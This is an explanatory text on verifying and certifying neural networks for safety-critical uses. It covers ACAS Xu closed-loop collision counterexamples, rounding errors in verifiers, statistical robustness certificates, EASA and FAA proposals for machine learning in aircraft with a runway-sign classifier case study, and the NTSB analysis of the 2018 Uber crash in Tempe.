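Using a tree instead of a network is likely to reduce performance more on harder tasks. The trees that Julian and colleagues fitted to the ACAS Xu table disagreed with it far more often than a much smaller network did. However, these trees were fitted in the ordinary way, and VIPER's weighting might have confined more of the errors to states where errors do little harm.

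### A collision that the ten properties allow

All ten ACAS Xu properties are about a single piece of advice. Avoiding a collision takes a series of pieces of advice, and each one changes the inputs for the next. Checking the whole series, which researchers call closed-loop verification, requires both the network and a model of how the aircraft move.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether the early networks could lead to a collision. They rounded the inputs to a grid so that each cell had only one advisory. Starting from collisions, they worked backwards in time to find every cell from which the advice could lead to one. If no chain of cells had led back to an acceptable starting position, the rounded system would have been safe. When they found such a chain, they made the grid finer to see whether the collision was real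 or only a result of the rounding.

The assumptions favoured the networks: perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice instantly and another aircraft that flies in a straight line. Bak and Tran still found collisions, and these also occurred without the rounding. Here is part of one, with the time left until the aircraft are too close in height:

| Seconds left | Advice | Distance (feet) | Direction of the other aircraft |
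|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Weak right | 4,208 | 177° to the left (almost directly behind) |
| 12 | Weak right | 3,367 | 166° to the right |
| 8 | Weak right | 2,532 | 152° to the right |
| 7 | Strong right | 2,306 | 148° to the right |
| 5 | Strong right | 1,787 | 141° to the right |

The other aircraft is catching up from behind on the right, and the networks keep turning the drone right, into that aircraft's path. By the last row, the distance between them is shrinking by about 270 feet per second. At that rate, it falls below 500 feet, the usual limit for a near collision, before the five seconds are up.

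None of the ten properties covers these inputs, so the collision doesn't contradict any of the proofs. It also doesn't show how often such an encounter would happen, or that the networks are worse than the table, which also had some near collisions in simulation. Christensen and colleagues cite work that proved closed-loop safety for the simplified open-source networks. They also cite a comparison of methods for air-to-air collision avoidance, which found no tool that could both settle every query and handle large networks.

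### Rounding errors and wrong answers

Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit. So (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 comes to 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 comes to 1. Two computers that add a unit's inputs in different orders can therefore get different results from the same network. The differences are normally tiny, but they can change the advice where two scores are almost equal. Jia and Rinard used rounding errors in 2020 to find inputs that a network got wrong even though a verifier had certified them as safe.

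The verifiers round numbers too. Reluplex regularly measures its accumulated rounding error and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that were slightly outside the stated limits, so one verifier could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both would count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample had to meet the input limits exactly. If the counterexample's output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the verifier kept its points, but the organisers didn't use the result to overrule another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues point out that the reference program they use for these checks also rounds numbers.

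Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one. A benchmark called SAT ReLU tests for such errors by converting Boolean satisfiability problems with known solutions into networks, much as in the proof that network verification is NP-complete. It exposed 14 errors in SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier. A counterexample is easy to check, but a claim that none exists usually isn't, so the organisers hope eventually to require a proof that another program can check.

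### What the proofs about images cover

The limits in the ACAS Xu properties describe real encounters. For camera-based networks, most properties still concern local robustness and allow only tiny changes. In the transformer benchmark, each colour value in an image can change by one step out of 255. Another benchmark, meant for indoor robots, moves the camera by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. An engineer can learn little from either kind of proof about how a network will behave on a new street or at a different time of day.

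The properties can be made more meaningful by adding a second network that generates the pictures. In one benchmark, a generator turns a distance and four other numbers into a picture of a vehicle ahead, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The combined network has only five inputs, so the property can be that the estimated distance stays close to the one given to the generator. The best verifiers settled 20 of the 21 instances, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Each proof covers every picture that the generator can produce within the chosen ranges, but it doesn't cover a dirty lens or a low sun if the generator never produces them.

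### Certificates from random samples

*Bounding the Black Box* proposes that regulators set an acceptable failure rate and test for it statistically. Its method, RoMA, makes many small random changes to an input and, after each one, records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. It checks whether these values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), transforms them if they don't, and then calculates how often a value would exceed a set limit. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results for many inputs in a category and adds a margin of error.

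The method works on networks of any size or design, and the tester doesn't need to see the weights. On the ACAS Xu networks, its estimates were within 1 per cent of the exact failure rates and took less than 16 minutes. The exact method took hours, and on slightly larger networks it had produced no result after 24 hours. Aviation authorities also already ask for something closer to a failure rate than to a yes-or-no proof about one region.

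For very low failure rates, however, nearly all of the certainty comes from assuming a normal distribution (a bell curve). Suppose that in 1,000 samples the highest wrong confidence averages 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the limit is 0.5. The limit is then six standard deviations above the average, and a value from a normal distribution is that high only about once in a billion times. Without the assumption, 1,000 samples with no failures show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The samples can't confirm that the distribution is still normal so far above the highest value they contain. *Bounding the Black Box* acknowledges that the assumption fails in some settings and discusses language models given text with typing errors.

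The margin of error in gRoMA has a similar limitation. Its formula requires about 18,000 inputs for a margin of one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, and about 1.8 trillion for a margin of one in a million. Aviation's target for critical functions such as flight control is one failure in a billion hours. The units differ, but agreement within 1 per cent on ACAS Xu is weak support for claims at that level.

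Random samples also tend to miss failures that occupy a small part of the input space. The collision that Bak and Tran found depends on a particular combination of distance, direction, speeds and earlier advice. They reached it by working backwards from the crash, but a random test might never have tried that combination. Someone trying to cause a crash could search the same way, and RoMA's failure rates exclude attacks by design.

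## Europe's proposal for certifying machine learning in aircraft, applied to a runway-sign classifier

Companies that develop new software for airliners generally follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard that European and US authorities accept. The standard is designed for software written by people. A trained network cannot meet some of its requirements, and can meet others without becoming any safer.

How much the standard requires depends on the software's design assurance level (DAL), which reflects the worst likely result of a failure. At level A, a failure could destroy the aircraft. At level B, it could seriously injure or kill some of the people on board. At level C, it would noticeably reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload. At level D, it would have a minor effect, and at level E, it would have none.

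### Requirements, links and coverage

At levels A to C, developers start with high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They break these down into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to turn straight into code. Reviewers check that every requirement has code and look for code that no requirement explains, because it might do something nobody intended. Designers sometimes add a "derived" requirement, which doesn't come from any higher one, and they must report it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

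Developers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At level B, every decision in the code must also come out both true and false. At level A, the tests must show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. If tests based on the requirements never reach a line of code, either a test is missing or the line has no purpose.

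The four-unit braking network shows why this means little for trained weights. A program that runs the network needs only a loop that computes each unit, a comparison inside the ReLU and a final comparison of the score with zero. In a test at 5 m/s with an obstacle 10 metres away, the score is −3.35, so the vehicle correctly doesn't brake. This test runs every line, and the comparison inside the ReLU comes out both ways because h₁ is on and h₂ is off. In a second test with the obstacle at 4 metres, the score is 2.65 and the vehicle correctly brakes, so the final comparison has now come out both ways too. Each decision has only one condition, so these two tests give full coverage even at level A.

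Suppose the weights on h₂ and h₃ are mistakenly 0 instead of 1.67. Both tests still pass, with the same coverage, because those two units output zero at 5 m/s. But at 30 m/s the vehicle would brake 40 metres from an obstacle instead of 90. Large networks have the same weakness. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give a network 100 per cent coverage.

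Traceability also fails, because no particular weight implements "recognise a sign in fog", and nobody can pick out the weights that serve no requirement. The networks that identified military vehicles partly by the ground behind them in effect had a derived requirement. DO-178C would require the designers to report it, but they couldn't because they didn't know about it.

### What EASA proposes instead

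The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA's consultation list, the comment period ended on 10 March 2026. EASA describes the proposal as a response to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as risk management, data and human oversight. These requirements apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108 of the Act, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules must take them into account.

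EASA develops the technical detail in a series of concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. The papers are not law. EASA stated in Issue 02 that the text was not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", but that the agency could refer to it in individual certification projects.

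The main idea is learning assurance, which means planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the result performs well enough on new inputs. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W:

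1. Developers define the operational design domain (ODD) and the data they need to represent it.
2. They collect and label the data, check their quality, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They train the model on the ground and freeze its weights.
4. They test the frozen model on data it has not seen.
5. They convert the model into code for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
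6. They check that code by ordinary methods and test the whole system against the original requirements.

The first four steps form the learning V and the last two belong to the conventional V. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers have to qualify their training tools only if they want credit for the training process. EASA prefers that they rely on tests of the frozen model. This partly answers the complaint that TÜV NORD's inspector made about safe.trAIn, whose training tools nobody had examined.

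Step 4 includes a demand for measurable limits on how much worse the model could be on new data than in testing. One standard formula needs only the number of independent test cases, n. With 95 per cent confidence,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(3.0/(2n))

where 3.0 is the natural logarithm of 1/0.05, rounded. If a network gets 1 per cent of 1,000 test images wrong, its true error rate is at most 4.9 per cent. With 10,000 images, the limit is 2.2 per cent. The formula assumes that new images come from the same source as the test images, so a test on simulated airports gives a limit for simulated airports. Developers must also show robustness, meaning that the model copes with noise, small changes to its input and unfavourable conditions.

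An inspector can trace an output of ordinary software to the rule that produced it. A learned model doesn't allow this, so the inspector can only use the ODD to check that the output occurred in conditions for which the developers have evidence. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Issue 03, reports that EASA calls the ODD a "proxy" for traceability. The proxy is weak because it doesn't show what the model responded to. The military networks relied on the background even in the conditions they had trained for, and a list of viewing angles and types of weather would not have exposed this.

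EASA also asks for two kinds of explanation. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need technical detail about how the model reaches its outputs. Pilots need much less detail, but they need it in time to act. In a system that reads runway signs, the pilot might see a box around the sign with its meaning written beside it, while an engineer might study a heat map of the pixels that influenced the result.

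### Rules that nobody combined

Symbolic AI solves problems by drawing inferences from stored facts and rules, and people can read the rules. EASA calls these methods "logic- and knowledge-based". Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* includes expert systems, search and optimisation among them, and gives large language models as an example of a hybrid with machine learning. In Issue 02, EASA observed that some applicants were returning to knowledge-based methods because of aviation's strict safety standards.

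According to mefby, Issue 03 nevertheless treats symbolic AI differently from ordinary software. In an ordinary program, people write every rule into the code. In a symbolic system, a reasoning engine combines rules from a knowledge base and can reach conclusions that nobody wrote down. For example, suppose a taxiing system has these three rules:

- An aircraft that has passed a holding-position sign is in the runway area.
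- An aircraft in the runway area must leave it without delay.
- An aircraft without clearance must stop.

Each rule is sensible by itself, but when the engine applies them together, an aircraft that passes the sign without clearance must both stop and keep moving. With 30 yes-or-no facts, there are about a billion situations in which other conflicts could occur.

Code coverage is no more useful here than for a network, because the rules are data that the engine reads. A test can run every line of the engine while using only a few of the rules. But an engineer can link the third rule to a written requirement and correct it without changing the others, which nobody can do with a single weight in a network. Doctors could similarly redraw the asthma term in the pneumonia model.

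EASA requires developers to show that a machine-learning system's training data are correct, complete and representative, and to show the same for the knowledge base of a knowledge-based system. By mefby's account, EASA accepts that neither kind of system can be checked exhaustively, and aims to keep the remaining uncertainty within limits. The agency evidently doesn't regard readable rules as sufficient evidence of safe behaviour.

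### A camera that reads runway signs

A holding-position sign marks a point that an aircraft may not pass without a controller's permission. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, in *Runway Sign Classifier*, describe a system that finds and reads such signs in images from a forward-facing camera. They planned three versions, and the last column here applies EASA's AI levels, which depend on how much authority the system has:

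| Version | Function | DAL | Likely AI level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight bag | Shows signs to pilots, who still look out for themselves | D | 1 |
| Safety monitor | Warns or brakes if the aircraft is about to pass a sign without permission | C | 1 for warnings, 2 for braking |
| Autonomy | Guides an aircraft that taxis by itself | A or B | 3 |

The team began with the flight-bag version. TUM's *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications* reports a precision of 99 per cent on an independent test set and lists all the objectives for level D as satisfied or justified. This was the easier case, because low-level requirements and structural coverage are mandatory at level C but not at level D.

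For level C, the team treated the datasets as high-level requirements, because they determine what the network does, and treated the trained network as the low-level requirements and design. The datasets had to meet written data requirements, which specified images from three airports (San Francisco, Boston and San Diego), in four kinds of weather and at four times of day, with three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. The DataTrace tool linked each image to the conditions it represents, and the team used these links to look for gaps and check samples of images.

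This restores traceability for the data, but the links have the same weakness as code coverage, because every condition can be linked to an image while many combinations of conditions are missing. Four well-chosen images could include all 20 conditions, which combine in 1,296 ways. A few of these combinations, such as snow in San Diego, hardly matter. The team also checked how its images were distributed, which would reveal a set that small but might not reveal a missing combination such as fog at dusk in Boston.

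The images show signs 10 to 16 metres away. An aircraft taxiing at 10 m/s (about 20 knots) and braking at 3 m/s² needs 17 metres to stop, so at that speed automatic braking would come too late. The system would need a speed limit in its ODD, or evidence from longer distances.

### Two networks that must agree

The level C version uses two networks. YOLOv2 finds and classifies signs in one pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain a sign and then examines them. Different people developed the two networks, in different programming languages. YOLOv2 was trained on images from the FlightGear flight simulator, and Faster R-CNN on images from another simulator, X-Plane.

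A conventional program, the safety monitor, compares their outputs. If they name different signs or place the sign too far apart, it marks the output as invalid. To compare positions, it divides the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area they cover, the same kind of score that safe.trAIn used for its track network. The score averaged 0.66 on the FlightGear test images. The team set the minimum at 0.32 so that the system would be available more than 95 per cent of the time.

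That limit is loose, since two boxes of equal size can be offset by half their width and still pass, with a score of 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. This may be harmless when the system mainly has to identify the sign, but the team derived the limit from how often the output would be lost, not from how large an error would be dangerous.

The second network had an average precision of 100 per cent on its test data. Dmitriev and colleagues don't report the number of test images or a separate figure for missed signs, which are the greater danger in a system that is supposed to stop an aircraft.

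As with safe.trAIn's redundant detectors, the safety argument depends on the networks rarely making the same mistake, because the monitor catches a wrong answer only if the other network gives a different one. Using two simulators helps, since a network that relied on FlightGear's scenery would probably disagree with one that had learned from X-Plane's. But neither network trained on real photographs, so a faded or dirty sign of a kind that neither simulator draws could mislead both. The team measured how closely the networks agreed, which doesn't show how often they are wrong together.

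### Which objectives the classifier met

Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. They count 14 as met directly, mostly through reviews and tests of the trained networks. They covered another four, which concern the finished code, by testing the networks themselves rather than code running on an aircraft computer. They justify the remaining five by the use of two networks and a monitor.

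Trained weights can't meet four of those five objectives: identifying derived requirements, tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones, covering the low-level requirements with tests, and covering the code. The fifth is an analysis of how parts of the program exchange data and control one another. The paper's summary attributes this one to the architecture as well, but according to its detailed table, traditional methods could meet the objective and the study did not apply them.

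The monitor helps protect the system if one network fails, but it doesn't supply the missing information about what either network has learned. The claim to level C therefore depends on accepting this protection as a substitute for understanding the networks. Aviation has long accepted something similar for conventional equipment, where two independent parts can each have a lower level than the system they form. In the classifier, each network counts as level D and the system as level C.

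EASA's current policy, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, seems to rule out the step that the classifier depends on. They report that a learned component gets no reduction in level just because it is part of a larger system. According to mefby, Issue 03 offers another route to a reduction. An EASA board could lower an AI system's required level by one if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, but not where a failure could be catastrophic.

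### Why levels A and B remain closed

EASA will at first accept learned components only at level C or below. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to limited experience in service and a lack of accepted methods. The requirements DO-178C adds for levels A and B would not help much. These are mostly stricter coverage, which two tests achieved for the braking network, and more checking by people other than the developers. They give extra confidence in written code because they expose untested logic, but a network's logic is in its weights.

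A classifier that guides an aircraft without a pilot would also need a different architecture. When two networks disagree, the monitor can withhold the answer, but it can't determine which network is right. A pilot who is already steering can manage briefly without the answer, but an aircraft taxiing by itself would have to stop, possibly on a runway, or use another source of information. A third network could break the tie, but only if it didn't fail on the same inputs as the other two.

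Statistical evidence is also insufficient, because no practical set of test images can show that a system meets aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours. The Safety Nets for collision avoidance get around this problem by checking every entry in a finite table, but nobody can list every possible picture of a runway.

The planned industry standard has the same upper limit. A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International, based in the United States, has worked on it since 2019. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) restricts the first edition to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, at level C or below. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in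 June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and the accompanying reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

EASA's second proposal is also late, or nearly late. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the agency would issue it in 2026, but EASA's summary of its AI work for the September conference mentions only the first proposal. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes the agency as still working out how to apply its framework to individual areas of aviation.

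### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started later than EASA and has concentrated on individual applications. It released its plan, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, in August 2024, according to an FAA presentation (2024). The roadmap keeps existing safety requirements wherever they are adequate and starts with less critical uses. It also advises against describing AI as a copilot or colleague, because this obscures the designer's responsibility for what the system does.

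The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Test results and proofs apply to particular weights. The training step that raised a weight in the braking network from 1.0 to 1.033 produced a different function, so any proof about the old one would need repeating. The FAA's first approvals will therefore be for learned AI. A designer can still collect data in service and release a new version, but Unmanned Airspace quotes the roadmap as warning that the need to assure each update limits how often this can happen.

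One of the roadmap's examples misleadingly describes the collision-avoidance system ACAS X as using risk models developed through machine learning. The tables that authorities have accepted come from applying dynamic programming to a model and penalties that engineers wrote. ACAS X seems to fit better in EASA's category of logic- and knowledge-based methods, which includes optimisation. How much experience an authority has with AI therefore depends heavily on which methods it counts as AI.

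The FAA's clearest precedent is a small one, a compact neural network that Collins Aerospace wanted to use to recommend cruising altitudes in place of an algorithm that needed more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is level D. Collins described the network, its ODD, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved a method for showing compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the network got no concessions for being only part of a larger program. The network did have an advantage over the runway-sign classifier, because engineers could use the original algorithm to calculate the intended answer for any input.

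The FAA has reservations about ED-324 because the draft emphasises how developers build a model more than how the finished model behaves. It wants requirements and evidence for each system on six characteristics:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones
- how the model behaves inside and outside its ODD
- the expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
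- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The runway-sign study is weak by this standard because it gives few measurements of the finished system, although it documents its process carefully and relies on peer review for many of its objectives. It postpones work on robustness and on recognising unfamiliar inputs. EASA is concerned that ED-324 will come too late for its rules, and wants the standard to keep covering air traffic control as well as aircraft. If the two authorities end up with different requirements, manufacturers may have to certify the same network twice.

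*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, also describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Must anyone be able to read the rule?

Werner and colleagues object that EASA sets objectives without specifying tools or processes for meeting them. EASA left that work partly to industry standards and partly to MLEAP, a research project on generalisation, data and robustness. This division is reasonable, but the main standard is still a draft. Dmitriev and colleagues found smaller gaps in EASA's 2023 guidance. For example, it had no objective for checking that a model's test procedures are correct, an objective that DO-178C's supplement for model-based development includes.

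A deeper objection is that EASA would approve a rule that nobody can read. The agency asks for explanations suited to each audience, and it expects additional safety measures where engineers can't fully understand a model's logic. Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes applies here, since an engineer who studies heat maps may misunderstand the rule. Choosing a more interpretable model is one way to meet EASA's explainability objectives, but developers don't have to do so even when that model is equally accurate.

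The objection is stronger for recommending an altitude than for reading signs. The inputs to an altitude recommendation are meaningful numbers, and Collins already had a conventional algorithm. Saving computation is a modest reason to give up a rule that people wrote, although the low risk makes the choice easier to defend. No comparable conventional algorithm exists for reading signs from pixels.

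Doctors found the pneumonia model's dangerous rule about asthma by reading the model, and ordinary testing would have missed it. EASA's learning assurance might have caught the rule earlier. A careful definition of the ODD would have specified that the model was for patients not yet admitted, while every patient in the main dataset had been in hospital. But a reviewer would still have had to realise that this difference mattered for asthma, and none of the 46 features recorded the treatment that led to the rule.

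## How written rules and a learned classifier combined in the 2018 Tempe crash

In 2018, Uber's automated test cars used a learned model to recognise what was around them and written rules to decide what to do. On the night of 18 March, one of them hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary.

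The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The report mentions that the system relied on machine learning but doesn't describe the classifier's design.

### The last six seconds

The software combined data from lidar, radar and cameras to classify each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path and planned a path for the car that would avoid the object. The car was travelling at about 72 km/h in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was crossing from its left.

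| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
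| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round it to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering round is no longer possible; one-second pause in braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Pause ends; alarm sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had already slowed a little, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

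### How the software predicted paths

Written rules gave most classes of object a typical goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, but if the software kept classifying them as pedestrians and measured their movement, it could predict that they would cross.

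The software also used an object's earlier positions, but it discarded them whenever it reclassified the object. After each change, it treated Herzberg as a new object with no history of movement. So 1.5 seconds before impact, it classed her as stationary and planned to steer round her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

Her earlier positions were enough to predict the collision. When the radar first detected her, she was about 3 metres from the kerb of the central reservation. After 1.7 seconds, she had just entered the left lane, which began about 6 metres from the kerb, so she was walking at roughly 1.8 m/s. The car's lane began 4.1 metres further on. At that pace she would reach it about 2.4 seconds later, which was 1.5 seconds before the impact. She is first recorded as partly in the lane at that same time in the log.

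The car was 74 metres away when the pedestrian entered the left lane. Steady braking at 2.7 m/s² from 20 m/s would have stopped it in that distance, and the software could brake at up to 7 m/s². Instead of braking, the software classified her as a vehicle and predicted that she would continue along the left lane.

### Changing one part at a time

If the software had kept her earlier positions, her steady sideways movement would have been visible even as the classifier changed its classification. If the classifier had instead identified her as a pedestrian throughout, the software might have predicted the crossing from her speed and direction, even with its original rules. Either change could have prevented the crash, so neither the classifier nor the rule that discarded her earlier positions explains it alone.

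The software might have predicted Herzberg's path wrongly even if it had kept her in a single wrong class. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, it had some earlier positions to use and still predicted a path along the lane. But those positions covered at most 0.3 seconds, in which she would have moved about half a metre.

In one passage, the NTSB writes that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. This fits poorly with its description of the software, which considered crosswalks when predicting the path of an object it had already classified. The report doesn't establish why the classifier failed. One guess is that its training data included few people pushing bicycles across the road at night.

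After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. When Uber replayed the sensor data through a version from September 2018, that version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier document from the same investigation, notes that this version also contained other changes, so the simulation can't show which change caused the improvement.

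Someone could have found the gap in the rules by reading them, as with the Patriot's over-broad missile criteria. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such people. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. A reviewer who compared the training course with the path-prediction rules would have found that the software had no goal for these pedestrians.

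### Why the car didn't brake hard

Uber designed the braking rules partly to compensate for weaknesses in the perception system. It was concerned that the car would brake violently for hazards that didn't exist, so it limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding these limits, the software held back braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It then braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually.

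Removing only the one-second pause would have changed little. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software could no longer prevent the collision within its limits, so the rule against braking hard only to reduce the force of an impact would have applied immediately. The operator would have heard the alarm a second earlier.

Removing that second rule as well would have had a limited effect. At a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact, and a rough calculation from them suggests that it would still have hit Herzberg at 50 to 55 km/h. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the same calculation gives about 35 km/h. By this stage, braking could at best have made the crash less severe or delayed the car long enough for her to get clear.

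### The operator, the Volvo's brakes and the company

Uber's design relied on the operator in an emergency, but the software gave no alert when the pause began. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to react. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. The NTSB gave this failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

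The NTSB also cited research showing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, and the company rarely checked the video from the camera facing the operator.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movement and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, so a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, is stronger evidence. It repeated the encounter with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or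 slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, so that both systems could run together.

At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB listed the unit's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing causes, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs.

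### What the log made possible

The investigators could separate these causes because each stage of the software passed a named result to the next, and the car recorded those results. They could read the class, the predicted path, the planned manoeuvre and the start of the pause, and match each one to a written rule. The log recorded when the class changed but not why, so their explanation does not cover how the classifier chose each class.

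The investigators also depended on Uber, which supplied the data and played back the sensor recordings for them. A senior manager from Uber's self-driving unit belonged to the NTSB group that studied the automation. Volvo's own recorders confirmed the car's movements, but only Uber's data included the classes and predicted paths.

An end-to-end system, in which one learned model turns sensor data into control commands, would not produce these intermediate results unless its designers added them. If a single network had mapped images to braking, the log might contain only the video and a brake command that stayed near zero. The network might have avoided this particular fault, because it would have no class label whose change could erase an object's history. If it had failed anyway, investigators would have found it much harder to find the cause.

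Engineers could make up for some of this by saving every sensor input together with the exact weights in use. Investigators could then rerun the network on edited scenes, for instance with the bicycle removed or the road brightened, to see what made it brake. They would need to interpret the results carefully, because an edited image may be unlike anything in the training data. Tests in which researchers black out parts of radar images have the same problem.

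Another option is a probe, a small model that estimates a named quantity from the network's activations. Engineers would label many recorded frames by whether a person was in the road, fit a linear model to the activations for those frames, and run it on the recording of the crash. This would give the probability that a person was in the road at each moment, somewhat like the column of classes in Uber's log. But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use for braking. Investigators could test whether the network uses it by changing the activations that the probe uses and seeing whether the brake command changes too, much as researchers removed frequencies from the addition network.

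Designers could also train the network to output objects and predicted paths alongside the brake command. The log would look like Uber's but would be weaker evidence of why the car did or did not brake. Uber's software computed the planned manoeuvre from the predicted path, whereas the network might output a correct path and a brake command that does not depend on it.

### The road standards

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and the braking rules worked as designed. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, is a framework for preventing hazards caused by malfunctions, so it fits the crash poorly. Its software volume, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), is still current. A working draft for the next edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (comment period closed 3 March 2026), keeps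 the focus on malfunctions.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system's specification or performance is inadequate. The Tempe software's missing goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks is an example of inadequate specification, and its unstable classifier is an example of inadequate performance. A revision with the same title was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

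UL 4600 adds a method for building and assessing a safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements for tracking objects. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), which was still the latest in June 2026, extended the standard to lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

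ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds guidance for learned components. It deals with inadequate outputs as well as errors and describes properties of AI systems that can support a safety argument, but it doesn't cover deep networks in detail. ISO has marked it for revision and in June 2026 began a companion report on applying it to particular uses in vehicles.

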